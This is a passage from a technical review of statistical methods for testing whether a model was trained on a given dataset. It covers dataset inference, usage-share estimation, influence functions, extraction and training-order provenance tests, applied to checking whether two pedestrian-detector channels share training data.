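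The measured rates are more relevant to B if its training code and settings survive and only the data records are lost. The manufacturer can then train reference models the way B was trained, leaving the unknown rest of B's corpus as the main difference. Varying the stand-in images, for instance by using footage from several countries, would give some idea of how much that difference matters.

The manufacturer may also have once made a suitable random draw for some other reason. Suppose that years ago it released a random part of A's corpus as a public dataset and kept the rest private, along with the original list. The private images are then a fair comparison for the released ones, because only chance decided which images were released. If B's detector has clearly lower losses on the released images, its supplier probably trained on them or on something derived from them. Comparing the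 two groups as a whole also gives much more statistical power than judging images one at a time.

An outsider could not run this test without the private images and proof that the draw was random. The test works best if the manufacturer drew whole recording drives instead of single frames, because a private frame taken a fraction of a second after a released one looks almost the same, and a detector trained on the released frame would have a low loss on both.

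## Estimating what share of a dataset a model was trained on

A test that is too weak to judge one image can still be useful on 10,000 images at once. Suppose channel B's average loss is lower on images its supplier used for training than on similar unused images, by a tenth of the standard deviation across images. Judging a single image by its loss would then be right about 52% of the time. But if the manufacturer could compare 10,000 used images with 10,000 unused ones, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of √(2/10,000), or 0.014 standard deviations. The gap would be seven times that, far too large to be chance.

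Averaging also makes every other consistent difference between the groups easier to detect, which causes most of the problems with pooled tests. If the manufacturer had filmed one group in slightly better light, the effect would be invisible in any one image, but over 10,000 images it could look like proof of training.

### Dataset inference

Dataset inference is a statistical test of whether a developer trained a model on a given dataset, taken as a whole. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposed it as a way to prove that a competitor had stolen a model or its data. The test measures an image's margin, its distance from the point where the classifier changes its answer. An outsider can estimate the margin by adding noise to the image step by step until the answer changes. Training increases the training images' margins, so they tend to withstand more noise.

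In a simplified mathematical model with 50,000 training examples, a test on one example is right 52.6% of the time, while the pooled test is almost never wrong. With real image classifiers, as few as 50 of the owner's images were enough to reach more than 99% confidence.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models. The owner supplies the suspect texts and a set of comparable texts that the developer cannot have had. The investigator calculates 52 membership scores for each text, most of them variations on the loss. The investigator then uses half of the texts to fit a linear model that gives more weight to the scores that separate the two sets, applies the model to the other half, and compares the two sets' results with a t-test. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the developer had not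 used the suspect texts.

On Pythia's largest model, 1,000 texts were enough to detect the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, the public text collection Pythia was trained on. The p-values were below 0.1 for every part and often below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts would have been enough.

The estimate depends on the comparison texts coming from the same source as the suspect ones. A difference in age alone can be mistaken for evidence of training, as it can in single-item tests. The paper suggests using an author's unpublished drafts for comparison, but the objections that Zhang and colleagues raised apply to this approach.

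### False positives on separate data from the same source

Two suppliers who film similar streets with similar cameras have data from nearly the same distribution. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that the 2021 version of the test gives false positives on such data. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 randomly in half and trained the "owner's" classifier on one half and an independent classifier on the other. They did the same with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and then tested for the owner's images using only ten of them.

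| The classifier's training data | Typical p-value, CIFAR-10 | Typical p-value, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's half | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| The other half | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² |
| The public comparison images | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The test wrongly flags the classifier in the middle row, whose training set shares no image with the owner's, so that row should look like the bottom one. Using more images, up to 100, increased the test's confidence in the false result. The 2021 experiments did not reveal this error because their innocent classifier, like the one in the bottom row, had been trained on the comparison images and so had larger margins on them.

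Szyller and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two networks trained on separate samples from one distribution have similar margins on the same image, and they attribute the false positives to this. The similarity explains why the innocent classifier resembles the owner's, but not fully why a classifier trained on neither the owner's images nor the comparison images responds so differently to the two sets. Some unnoticed difference between the sets may have contributed. Neither more data nor a larger network for scoring the margins removed the false positives.

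A positive result on channel B could therefore mean only that its supplier filmed the same kind of street. For a safety assessor, this error is on the cautious side, since it casts doubt on channels that may be independent. But a test that comes out positive whether or not the suppliers shared data can't show whether they did.

The test can also miss data that a model was trained on. Szyller and colleagues trained a classifier on the owner's own images using adversarial training, which adds small disturbances to the images designed to cause mistakes. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the test no longer detected the data, while accuracy fell by 6 and 13 percentage points respectively. They describe this as a way for a thief to escape detection, but a supplier might use adversarial training simply to make a pedestrian detector more robust.

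The language-model version seems to avoid the false positives. Maini and colleagues randomly split the Pile's held-out texts in two, treated one half as the suspect set and compared it with the other. Pythia had been trained on different texts from the same sources, the same situation that led to false positives for the image classifiers, yet the p-value stayed above 0.1 for every part of the Pile. This is probably because a random split leaves no difference between the halves to detect. However, some ways of cleaning the scores before the t-test did produce false positives.

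A manufacturer seldom has such a split. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (2024) and *Data Taggants* (2025) both object that earlier methods offer no guarantee against false positives. Both favour altering the data before release, which is no longer possible for channel B.

### Pretrained encoders

Many detectors start from an encoder, a network that someone else pretrained to turn images into embeddings. If the encoders in two channels learned from the same images, the channels share training data that would not appear in either supplier's own image lists. Researchers have developed dataset-ownership tests for encoders, mainly to help owners of public datasets detect unauthorised use.

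*Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines encoders trained to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture. The embeddings are more similar when the picture was in the encoder's training set.

1. Train a "shadow" encoder on unrelated images.
2. Crop images from the suspect dataset in several ways and measure how similar the embeddings of the crops are. Do the same with private images that the encoder's developer cannot have had. The difference between the two results is the gap.
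3. Measure the gap for the shadow encoder as well, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect encoder's gap is larger.

The shadow encoder learned from neither group of images. If the private images are harder, its gap should grow too, so comparing against it removes at least part of the effect of difficulty.

The test was right about every encoder trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNette (a ten-class subset of the large image collection ImageNet), including encoders trained on the other random half of the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, one older method detected only 20% of the encoders that had used the data, and another wrongly flagged 80% of those that had not.

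Xie and colleagues also detected ImageNet in ten publicly available encoders, using 0.1% of its images. They still detected it after turning one encoder into a classifier and training that on other data for up to 200 passes, which is encouraging because suppliers adapt encoders in much the same way. But all of these encoders had been trained on ImageNet, so the experiments could reveal missed detections but not false positives. The evidence that the test doesn't flag encoders that weren't trained on a dataset comes from the two small datasets, where the private images were the official test set.

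The method works poorly on encoders that learned by filling in hidden parts of images. For those, in *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) train a small network on part of the suspect dataset to reconstruct the embeddings of the hidden parts. They then check whether the rest of that dataset is easier to reconstruct than private images. The test detected ImageNet in ten such encoders. To check for false positives, they tested encoders pretrained on ImageNet for Food101, COCO and Places365. Because these are different collections, clearing those encoders is easier than clearing one that learned from the other half of the same dataset. Two suppliers' street scenes are closer to the harder case.

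### From yes or no to a share

Dataset usage inference estimates what fraction of a dataset a model was trained on. Developers often use only part of a dataset, and yes-or-no tests are unreliable in these cases. *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?* (Tong, Ye et al., 2025) found that such a test might report that a dataset was used when the developer had included 50% of it, but report that it was not used when the developer had included 60%.

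A raw count of flagged images includes the test's errors, but an investigator who knows the error rates can correct it. Let π be the share of the candidate images that the supplier used, and q the share that the test flags. Write FPR for the false positive rate and TPR (true positive rate) for the power. The flagged images consist of a fraction TPR of the used ones and a fraction FPR of the rest:

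q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the manufacturer runs a membership test on 10,000 of channel A's images and it flags 120, or 1.2%. The test has a power of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. The estimated share of the images that the supplier used is therefore (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 5%.

The uncertainty in π is large. With 10,000 images, q has a standard error of √(0.012 × 0.988 / 10,000), or 0.11 percentage points. Dividing by TPR − FPR, which is 0.04, gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points for π, so the 95% interval runs from about zero to 10%.

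That calculation treats the two error rates as exact. The next table shows how the estimated share changes if the false positive rate is slightly different, for this test and for a stronger one with 50% power. The stronger test would flag 345 images if the true share were 5%.

| Actual false positive rate | Estimate, power 5%, 120 flagged | Estimate, power 50%, 345 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
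| 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.2% | 0% | 4.6% |

With the weak test, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the false positive rate can change the estimated share of images the supplier used from a tenth to none. Testing all one million of A's images would shrink the interval to about 4.5 to 5.5%, but the first column would stay the same, so the result would only look more precise. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.2 points, the manufacturer would need about 10,000 images it knows the supplier did not use. Jebreel and colleagues found in their experiments that the actual false positive rate could be 33 times the intended one.

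If the power were 3% instead of 5%, the estimated share would double from 5% to 10%. A wrong value for the power matters less for an independence claim, because if the supplier used none of the dataset, q equals the false positive rate and the estimate is zero whatever the power.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the correction that uses average scores instead of counts. It subtracts the average score of known unused items from the candidates' average, then divides the result by the difference between the averages of known used and known unused items. This avoids choosing a threshold but requires known used items, and the manufacturer has no images that it knows channel B's supplier used.

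### Corrected counts with reference models

Tong and colleagues obtain the error rates from one or more reference models, each trained on a random half of the candidate set plus other similar images. They know which half each model was trained on, so they can run a membership test on the model, choose the threshold that gives the largest difference between TPR and FPR, and record both rates. Then they run the same test on the model under investigation and apply the formula.

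In their image experiments, they used 500 candidate images and a classifier training set of 25,000. They varied the share of candidate images used in training from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, ran 30 trials at each step, and reported the average error at the worst step. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy, the uncorrected count was off by 48 percentage points. The corrected count was off by 18 points with one reference model and 7 points with 42 reference models. This was the hardest of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, and in the other five, one reference model kept the error below 10 points.

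They also calculate 95% intervals, treating the error rates as exact, as in the worked example. The intervals were about 10 points wide and contained the true share more than 90% of the time.

Developers do not always choose images at random. When a simulated developer preferred the images that a standard method ranked as most informative, the worst error rose from 6 to 11 points. Channel B's supplier may well have been similarly selective, for instance by keeping images with many pedestrians.

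Tong and colleagues also tried the method on text. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, on the opening part of some books published in 2023 and estimated how much of each book they had used. The error was about 3 percentage points when the true share was 60% and 6 points when it was 100%. For books they had not used at all, the error was 17 points, the largest in the experiment.

For channel B, the method has the same weakness as LiRA. The manufacturer would have to train the reference models on stand-in images and might not know how B's supplier trained the detector.

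### Synthetic comparison images

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a single reference model for an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters would take more than 1,500 hours on an A100 graphics card. The paper's method takes 42.5 minutes for 1,000 images and requires neither reference models nor real images known to be absent from the training data.

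1. **Make synthetic non-members.** An image generator redraws each candidate image, keeping the general content but changing the details. The new pictures did not exist during training, so the developer cannot have used them. The generator must be of a different type from the model under test, because a model has an unusually low loss on pictures made by its own type.
2. **Autoencode the candidates.** Generated images contain fine traces of the generator, which would make them easy to tell from photographs. The investigator therefore compresses each candidate and reconstructs it with the same generator's autoencoder, so that both groups contain similar traces.
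3. **Calculate membership scores.** The investigator runs the model under test on both groups and calculates several scores for each image.
4. **Estimate the mixture.** The candidates are a mixture of used and unused images, while the synthetic group contains only unused ones. The investigator works out how much of the candidates' score distribution the synthetic images can account for, and attributes the rest to training.

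Łapacz and colleagues compare several ways of doing the last step. One reduces the scores to a single number per image and compares histograms, as in this invented example:

| Score | Synthetic images | Candidates | Candidates ÷ synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | 0.70 |
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| High | 10% | 35% | 3.5 |

The investigator scales the synthetic histogram down until it fits under the candidates' histogram everywhere. The largest multiple that fits is 0.70, so unused images can account for at most 70% of the candidates, and the investigator estimates that the model was trained on the other 30%.

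The estimate is correct only if used images never produce low scores. If some do, the calculation counts part of them as unused and the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, if a model responds identically to used and unused images, the estimate is near zero even if the developer used every candidate. The paper states the condition as a range of scores that only used images produce, but the calculation needs a range that used images never produce.

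Łapacz and colleagues tested the method on five image generators trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 candidate images and four ways of estimating the mixture. The table gives the average error in the estimated share, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

| Generator | Error with real unused images | Error with synthetic images and autoencoding |
|---|---|---|
| RAR-XXL | 0.041–0.086 | 0.058–0.083 |
| RAR-XL | 0.045–0.110 | 0.081–0.108 |
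| VAR-30 | 0.036–0.097 | 0.097–0.101 |
| VAR-24 | 0.080–0.174 | 0.112–0.126 |
| DiT-RF-XL (diffusion) | 0.065–0.095 | 0.219–0.279 |

The first four generators build an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. The fifth is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually removes it. For the diffusion model, autoencoding made all four estimators worse. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 2,000 reduced the error of two estimators and slightly raised that of the other two. All four errors stayed above 0.2, which suggests a consistent difference between the groups, because random error should shrink as the number of images grows. At the share where it was least accurate, one estimator had an error of 0.517.

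The result also depends on how strongly the generator changes the images. Reducing one setting from 0.5 to 0.4 doubled the average error on the two models tested. The researchers could identify the better setting because they knew the true shares.

If the generator moves or removes a pedestrian while redrawing a street scene, A's labels no longer fit the new image. This mismatch would raise Channel B's loss on the new image regardless of what B was trained on, so the estimate of how many of A's images the supplier used could be too high.

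### A true share of zero

The manufacturer wants to show that channel B's supplier used none of A's images. Łapacz and colleagues tested true shares up to 100% but excluded zero because, they argued, that case reduces to the yes-or-no question that dataset inference already answers. An assessor can't assume that dataset inference answers it reliably, since it produces false positives on similar data.

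The errors at other shares do not fill the gap either. The histogram method cannot return a negative share, and random variation will usually make the synthetic histogram stick out somewhere, so a small positive estimate is likely even when the true share is zero. Łapacz and colleagues allow a small tolerance for this, but even their best average error, 0.058, would be 58,000 of A's million images.

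The manufacturer can run the missing experiment itself by training, for example, 20 detectors on street images that exclude A's corpus, applying the chosen method to A's images each time, and recording the estimates. If these estimates range from zero to 8%, an estimate of 5% for channel B is no evidence that the supplier used A's images. The training images should come from similar streets and cameras, because similar data caused the false positives in dataset inference. The manufacturer should also train some detectors with 2% or 10% of A's images included. If the estimates for these detectors are no higher than for the others, a low estimate for channel B is no evidence of separate data either.

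## Tracing model behaviour back to training items

An investigator can start from a model's behaviour and look for the training items behind it, whereas a membership test starts from an image and checks how the model responds to it. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training item contributed to a given output, such as a failure to detect a half-hidden pedestrian. When a model recites a page of a novel, the method is extraction, and the recited text is itself the evidence.

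### Influence functions

The most direct way to find out what one image contributed to an error is to retrain the detector without it and see whether the error goes away. For channel A, that would mean a million retrainings. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model instead. Assume that training has found the weights with the lowest total loss over all training items, and let m be the output of interest, such as the detector's confidence in a box around the missed pedestrian. Leaving out item z would then change m by about

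Δm ≈ ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The last term, ∇ℓ(z), is the gradient of the loss on z. It has one number per weight, showing how fast the loss on z rises as that weight increases, and so measures how strongly training on z pushes each weight. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how tightly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives how far the weights would move if z were removed. They move furthest in directions that few other items constrain, so one badly labelled photograph of a rare scene can have more influence than many photographs of an empty motorway. The first term, ∇m, converts that movement into a change in the output.

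For example, suppose a model with one weight, θ, is trained on 100 numbers by minimising the sum of ½(θ − z)², which sets θ to their average, 5. For one of the numbers, 9, the gradient is 5 − 9 = −4. The Hessian is 100, and ∇m is 1 because the output is θ itself. The formula predicts that leaving out the 9 changes the average by 1 × (1/100) × (−4), or −0.04. Recalculating the average from the other 99 numbers gives a change of −0.0404.

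Neural networks make this much harder. A detector with ten million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, too large to invert directly. The formula also assumes that the loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) explain in *MAGIC* that influence estimates are near-perfect in that case, but that deep networks have no such closed-form solution, so most methods approximate the influence.

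### Three ways to calculate influence

EK-FAC keeps the formula but replaces H with an approximation built from much smaller matrices for each layer. TRAK instead shrinks the gradients by multiplying each one by a random matrix. This reduces millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients, so the matrix left to invert is small. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, used 20,480 numbers per image for a CIFAR-10 classifier. To reduce noise, they averaged over several models, each trained on a random half of the data. The original paper, *TRAK* (2023), also tried the method on a language model, to look for the training abstracts from which it had learned particular facts.

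MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly. It goes back through the training run one step at a time, works out how each item's weight in the loss affected the final output through that step, and adds up the contributions. This requires the original training code, data order and random seed. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and developers may have to modify their usual procedure to achieve that. If they do, the manufacturer might be explaining the errors of a slightly different detector from the one in the car.

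### Predictions compared with retraining

To test these methods, researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A correlation of 1 means the method put the retrained models in the right order. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training items. For a small CIFAR-10 classifier, MAGIC reached 0.96, while the existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the others did no better than chance. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because its formula is a straight-line approximation around the full dataset.

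These figures are for predicting how one specific model would have turned out, with the seed and data order fixed. The usual test uses the average over many seeds, and the older methods do better on it. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on random halves of a Wikipedia dataset and report a correlation of 0.464 for EK-FAC, averaged over ten models.

They also measured how much of a model's behaviour the training data can explain. For a typical CIFAR-10 test image, changing only the random seed produced 3.43 times as much variance in the classifier's response as changing which half of the data it was trained on. By their formula, even perfect predictions of the average response would correlate at only 1/√(1 + 3.43), or 0.48, with the results of a single retraining per subset. With five retrainings per subset, the maximum rises to about 0.77. For the two language models they fine-tuned, the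 variance ratios were much lower, at 0.19 and 0.39. If a pedestrian detector resembles the image classifier, some of its misses may have no identifiable cause in the training data.

Adding up the scores of single items can also miss the combined effect of a group. If 300 of A's images share the same labelling fault, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because training on the other 299 still produces the error. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares sums of individual scores with a model that predicts the effect of whole groups. In a task with twelve groups of training data, the group model's predictions had a correlation of 0.164 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.031 for the summed scores. Both correlations are poor, but the gap is a good reason to test suspicious images in groups.

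### The need for a pool that contains the answer

All of these methods divide responsibility among known training items. The manufacturer has those items for channel A but not for channel B. It could still score A's images using B's weights, because the gradient of the loss can be computed for any image, whether or not the supplier trained on it. If B wasn't trained on an image, the score estimates the effect of adding it, so a high score doesn't show that the supplier used the image. The method also can't identify images outside the pool being scored. If B's error came from footage that only the supplier had, the ranking of A's images would not include the cause.

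### From a shared miss to channel B

Attribution is more useful on channel A, where the pool is complete, for deciding what to test on channel B. Suppose both channels miss a man standing half behind a van in a new test image.

1. **Rank A's images.** Calculate each image's influence on A's confidence in a box around the man. The top of the list might contain many pictures in which annotators overlooked half-hidden people, including the woman at dusk.
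2. **Confirm the cause.** Retrain A without the top 500 images, and separately without 500 random ones, using several seeds for each. If A usually detects the man only after losing the top 500, they probably caused the miss.
3. **Test B on the same people.** Draw the missing boxes in those images and count how many of the overlooked people B misses.
4. **Find out how hard they are to see.** Run the same test on detectors trained without A's images or labels.

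Suppose annotators overlooked 500 people and B misses 350 of them. That number alone is weak evidence that B learned from the faulty labels, because people whom annotators overlook are hard for any detector to find. If the comparison detectors miss between 200 and 230, B is behaving as if it had learned from the same faulty labels. If they miss between 340 and 360, difficulty explains B's result. The comparison should use only detectors that also miss the man behind the van. Otherwise it is biased against B, because the investigator chose the images for their connection to a scene on which B was already known to fail.

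This is a membership test on a group of images. Its false positive rate is as hard to establish as that of the single-image tests, but it concentrates on the images most likely to make both channels fail. If B's supplier downloaded the same photographs but drew its own boxes correctly, B should do no worse than the comparison detectors.

### Reproduced passages as evidence

A language model sometimes continues a text word for word as the original does. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence of training if the passage is long and unpredictable. Let U be the set of passages that could plausibly have followed, and P the set of prompts that the investigator tried. If all the passages in U are about equally likely for a model that was not trained on the text, then

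false positive rate ≲ |P| / |U|

Even with only two plausible choices for each token, a passage of 50 tokens has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible versions. The chance that any of a million different prompts would produce the right one by luck is about one in a billion.

Some passages are more likely than others, and short ones can be easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this with OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public. Given the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, the model produced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases for passages in its training data and in 1.84% for comparable passages outside it. Prediction alone would therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. In another experiment, they used an automated search to find a prompt that made an older model, Llama 2, output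 a famous sentence by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one that made it output a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, long after the model's training.

Their solution is in effect the rank test described earlier, with comparison passages in place of the unused marks. An investigator who accepts only a passage that scores higher than all 999 comparison passages has a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. This guarantee holds only if the tested and comparison passages are alike apart from training. Their Wikipedia example compares entries from before the model's cutoff date with later ones, the kind of comparison Zhang and colleagues criticise for mixing up age and training.

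An investigator who can read the model's probabilities can test whether it was trained on a passage without waiting for it to output that passage. For books and Llama 3.1 70B, comparison with text from outside the training data gave probability thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens, or an average of roughly 29 to 38% per token. Sampling would practically never produce a passage with such a low probability, but a probability above the threshold is still evidence that the model was trained on the passage.

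Extraction establishes that the model was trained on the passage, or on something very close to it, but doesn't identify the file it came from. Two suppliers may have taken the same news report from different websites, but that difference hardly matters to an assessor interested in common causes.

### How much language models reproduce

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, with repeated text more likely to be memorised. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured the effect of repetition by giving models the start of a training document and checking whether they produced the next 50 tokens. One of the models, Comma, did so in 0.9% of attempts for text that occurred once in its training data and in 48.5% for text that occurred at least ten times, although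 the second figure is based on only 26 passages. For OLMo 3 the corresponding rates were 0.2% and 2.8%, so repetition doesn't guarantee memorisation.

Famous books are an extreme case. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial chatbots and obtained 76.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. Most of the experiments with other books yielded 10% or less.

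The figure also depends on how researchers measure it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B reproduced 7.2% of the tested passages from *The Great Gatsby* word for word when it always chose its most likely next token. The figure was 20.9% when the study instead counted passages to which the model gave a high enough probability.

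A failed extraction is very weak evidence that a developer didn't use a text. If a supplier had trained a model on 100 of A's documents, each appearing once, and the model reproduced such text at Comma's rate of 0.9%, there would still be about a 40% chance of extracting none of them.

### Why detectors and classifiers yield little

Image generators can produce near-copies of training pictures. If a generated street matched a photograph down to the arrangement of parked cars, the match would be hard to explain by chance. A pedestrian detector outputs only boxes and confidence scores, so an investigator would have to work backwards from its weights to recover its training images.

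One method reconstructs training images from a classifier's weights. Under certain conditions, the weights of a fully trained classifier equal a weighted sum of gradients from its training images, so the investigator starts with random images and adjusts them until a weighted sum of their gradients matches the known weights. But many sets of images can satisfy that equation. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that two training examples can be merged into one, or one split into two, without breaking the equation. If the training data don't fill all the dimensions of the input space, some solutions lie arbitrarily far from the real images. In the paper's experiments, reconstructions were worse when the investigator knew less about the data at the start. Training a network for longer also made reconstruction harder, even though the weights then satisfy the method's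 assumptions better.

*On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) makes the same point more generally: different datasets can lead to the same trained model. For instance, the straight line that best fits the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) also best fits (3, 3) and (5, 5), so it is impossible to tell from the line alone which pair was used.

*Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) recovers recognisable images from a classifier trained on the embeddings of just 100 pictures. Channel B's training set was probably thousands of times larger, so I would not expect to recover a usable image from the channel.

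### Approximating a dataset from weights

If a supplier fine-tuned a public model, an investigator can compare the weights before and after. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) search a large text collection for items whose summed gradients would push the original weights towards the final ones. They use the final model to label the items. They then train a new model on the selected texts and measure its performance.

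| Classification task | Random texts | Selected texts | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The selected texts were Wikipedia passages, and none came from the real training sets, so an investigator who treated them as a list of what the supplier had used would be wrong about every item. They were useful substitutes but hardly resembled the originals. On AG News, their optimal-transport distance to the real data was 1.07, only slightly below the 1.11 for random texts. In a separate check, a selection consisting entirely of real training texts had a distance of 0.685.

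The method did get closer to the real data when Morris and colleagues mixed some of it into the collection, and closer still as its share increased. If B's supplier started from a known public network, the manufacturer could therefore use A's corpus as the collection, which would again produce a ranking of candidates for further tests. The experiments cover only text, and the method requires the original weights as well as the final ones.

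### Matching output against a corpus

Anyone who holds a corpus can quickly search it for phrases from a model's written output. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the OLMo models, using the suffix arrays described earlier. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those made up of the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents for each. The researchers warn against interpreting a match as the cause of the output.

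This method works less well when the source has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. It did well on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results.

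OLMoTrace requires the model's full training data, which is missing for channel B. But if the channels were two chatbot filters that explain their decisions in writing, an investigator could index A's corpus and search it for phrases from B's explanations. A long, unusual match would suggest a shared text that nobody had thought to test for. The investigator could then check that text against comparison passages, as with any other extraction.

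### How to read a success or a failure

| Method | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution within A, confirmed by retraining | These images caused A's error; B's supplier may or may not have had them | The error may come from chance in training, or from a group of images with small individual effects |
| Testing B on the images behind A's error | B probably learned from the same labels, or from labels with the same fault | No sign of this fault in common; other shared data remain possible |
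| Extraction of a long, unusual passage | B was trained on the passage or a near-copy of it | Almost nothing, because models do not reproduce most of their training text |
| Reconstructing images from a detector's weights | A picture worth looking for in A's corpus, and no proof until the investigator finds it there | Nothing, because failure is the normal result |
| Selecting texts that explain a change in weights | Material that would have a similar effect in training | The collection may lack suitable texts |
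| Searching A's corpus for B's phrases | A candidate for shared text, stronger the longer and rarer the match | B may have paraphrased, or written nothing close to the shared text |

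## Testing whether the two models share an ancestor

If channel A's corpus is also lost and the manufacturer has only the two finished detectors, it can no longer test whether channel B was trained on A's images. But it can still check whether the detectors are related. This matters because two channels can share training data indirectly, through another model.

### Links that leave no shared files

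Many developers start from a backbone, such as one of the pretrained encoders described earlier, and add a smaller part that draws the boxes. If both suppliers used the same backbone, both detectors inherit what it learned, including any weakness on half-hidden people. One channel may also be a fine-tuned copy of the other, for instance if B's supplier licensed an early version of A's detector and trained it further on its own footage. Or both suppliers may have used the same large model, called a teacher, to draw the training boxes and save money on annotators.

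A search for shared items would miss all of these links, even if both corpora were complete. The shared backbone's training images are in neither supplier's collection. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, A's images influenced B through the weights, but B's own files contain only the later footage. A common teacher, like a shared labelling contractor, puts the same kind of faulty label on entirely different images.

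### The training-order test

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether one language model, B, derives from another, A. Models memorize recent training items better than early ones, so if B descends from A, B should assign slightly higher probabilities to texts that came late in A's training. If B is unrelated to A, the order of A's training data should make no difference to B's probabilities, because developers normally shuffle the data at random.

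1. Draw a random sample of texts from A's training log and note each text's position in the order.
2. Calculate the log-probability that B assigns to each text.
3. Subtract the log-probability that an unrelated reference model assigns to the same text. This removes much of the variation between easy and difficult texts.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the results and the positions.
5. Shuffle the positions many times and recalculate the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of correlations, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one.

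This test has the same guarantee against false positives as the rank test with random marks. If B is unrelated to A's training run and the investigator uses 999 shuffles, the real order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the highest correlation. In practice, the researchers use a known formula for the correlation's distribution instead of shuffling.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.02 over 1,000 texts is 0.6 standard errors above zero, and chance would produce one at least that high about a quarter of the time. Over 100,000 texts, the same correlation is 6.3 standard errors above zero, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

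Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, whose training order is public. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of the 29 Pythia versions and below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo versions. The test can also work when a model returns text but not probabilities, although it then needs more queries.

The three clearest failures were small models that fine-tuning had made worse at predicting general text, with losses between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the original models. The paper treats this damage as a serious drawback of escaping detection. But a supplier of a narrow safety filter may not care how well the filter predicts general text, so a negative result on a heavily fine-tuned filter is weak evidence that it has no connection to A.

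### Why the test misses shared data

The paper's control shows that the test can miss shared training text when two models saw it in different orders. Pythia's developers trained one series of models on the Pile and another on a deduplicated copy, each in its own random order. The largest models in the two series therefore learned from nearly the same text. Tested against the order of the deduplicated series, the 12-billion-parameter model from that series had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵⁷, while its counterpart from the other series had a p-value of 0.95.

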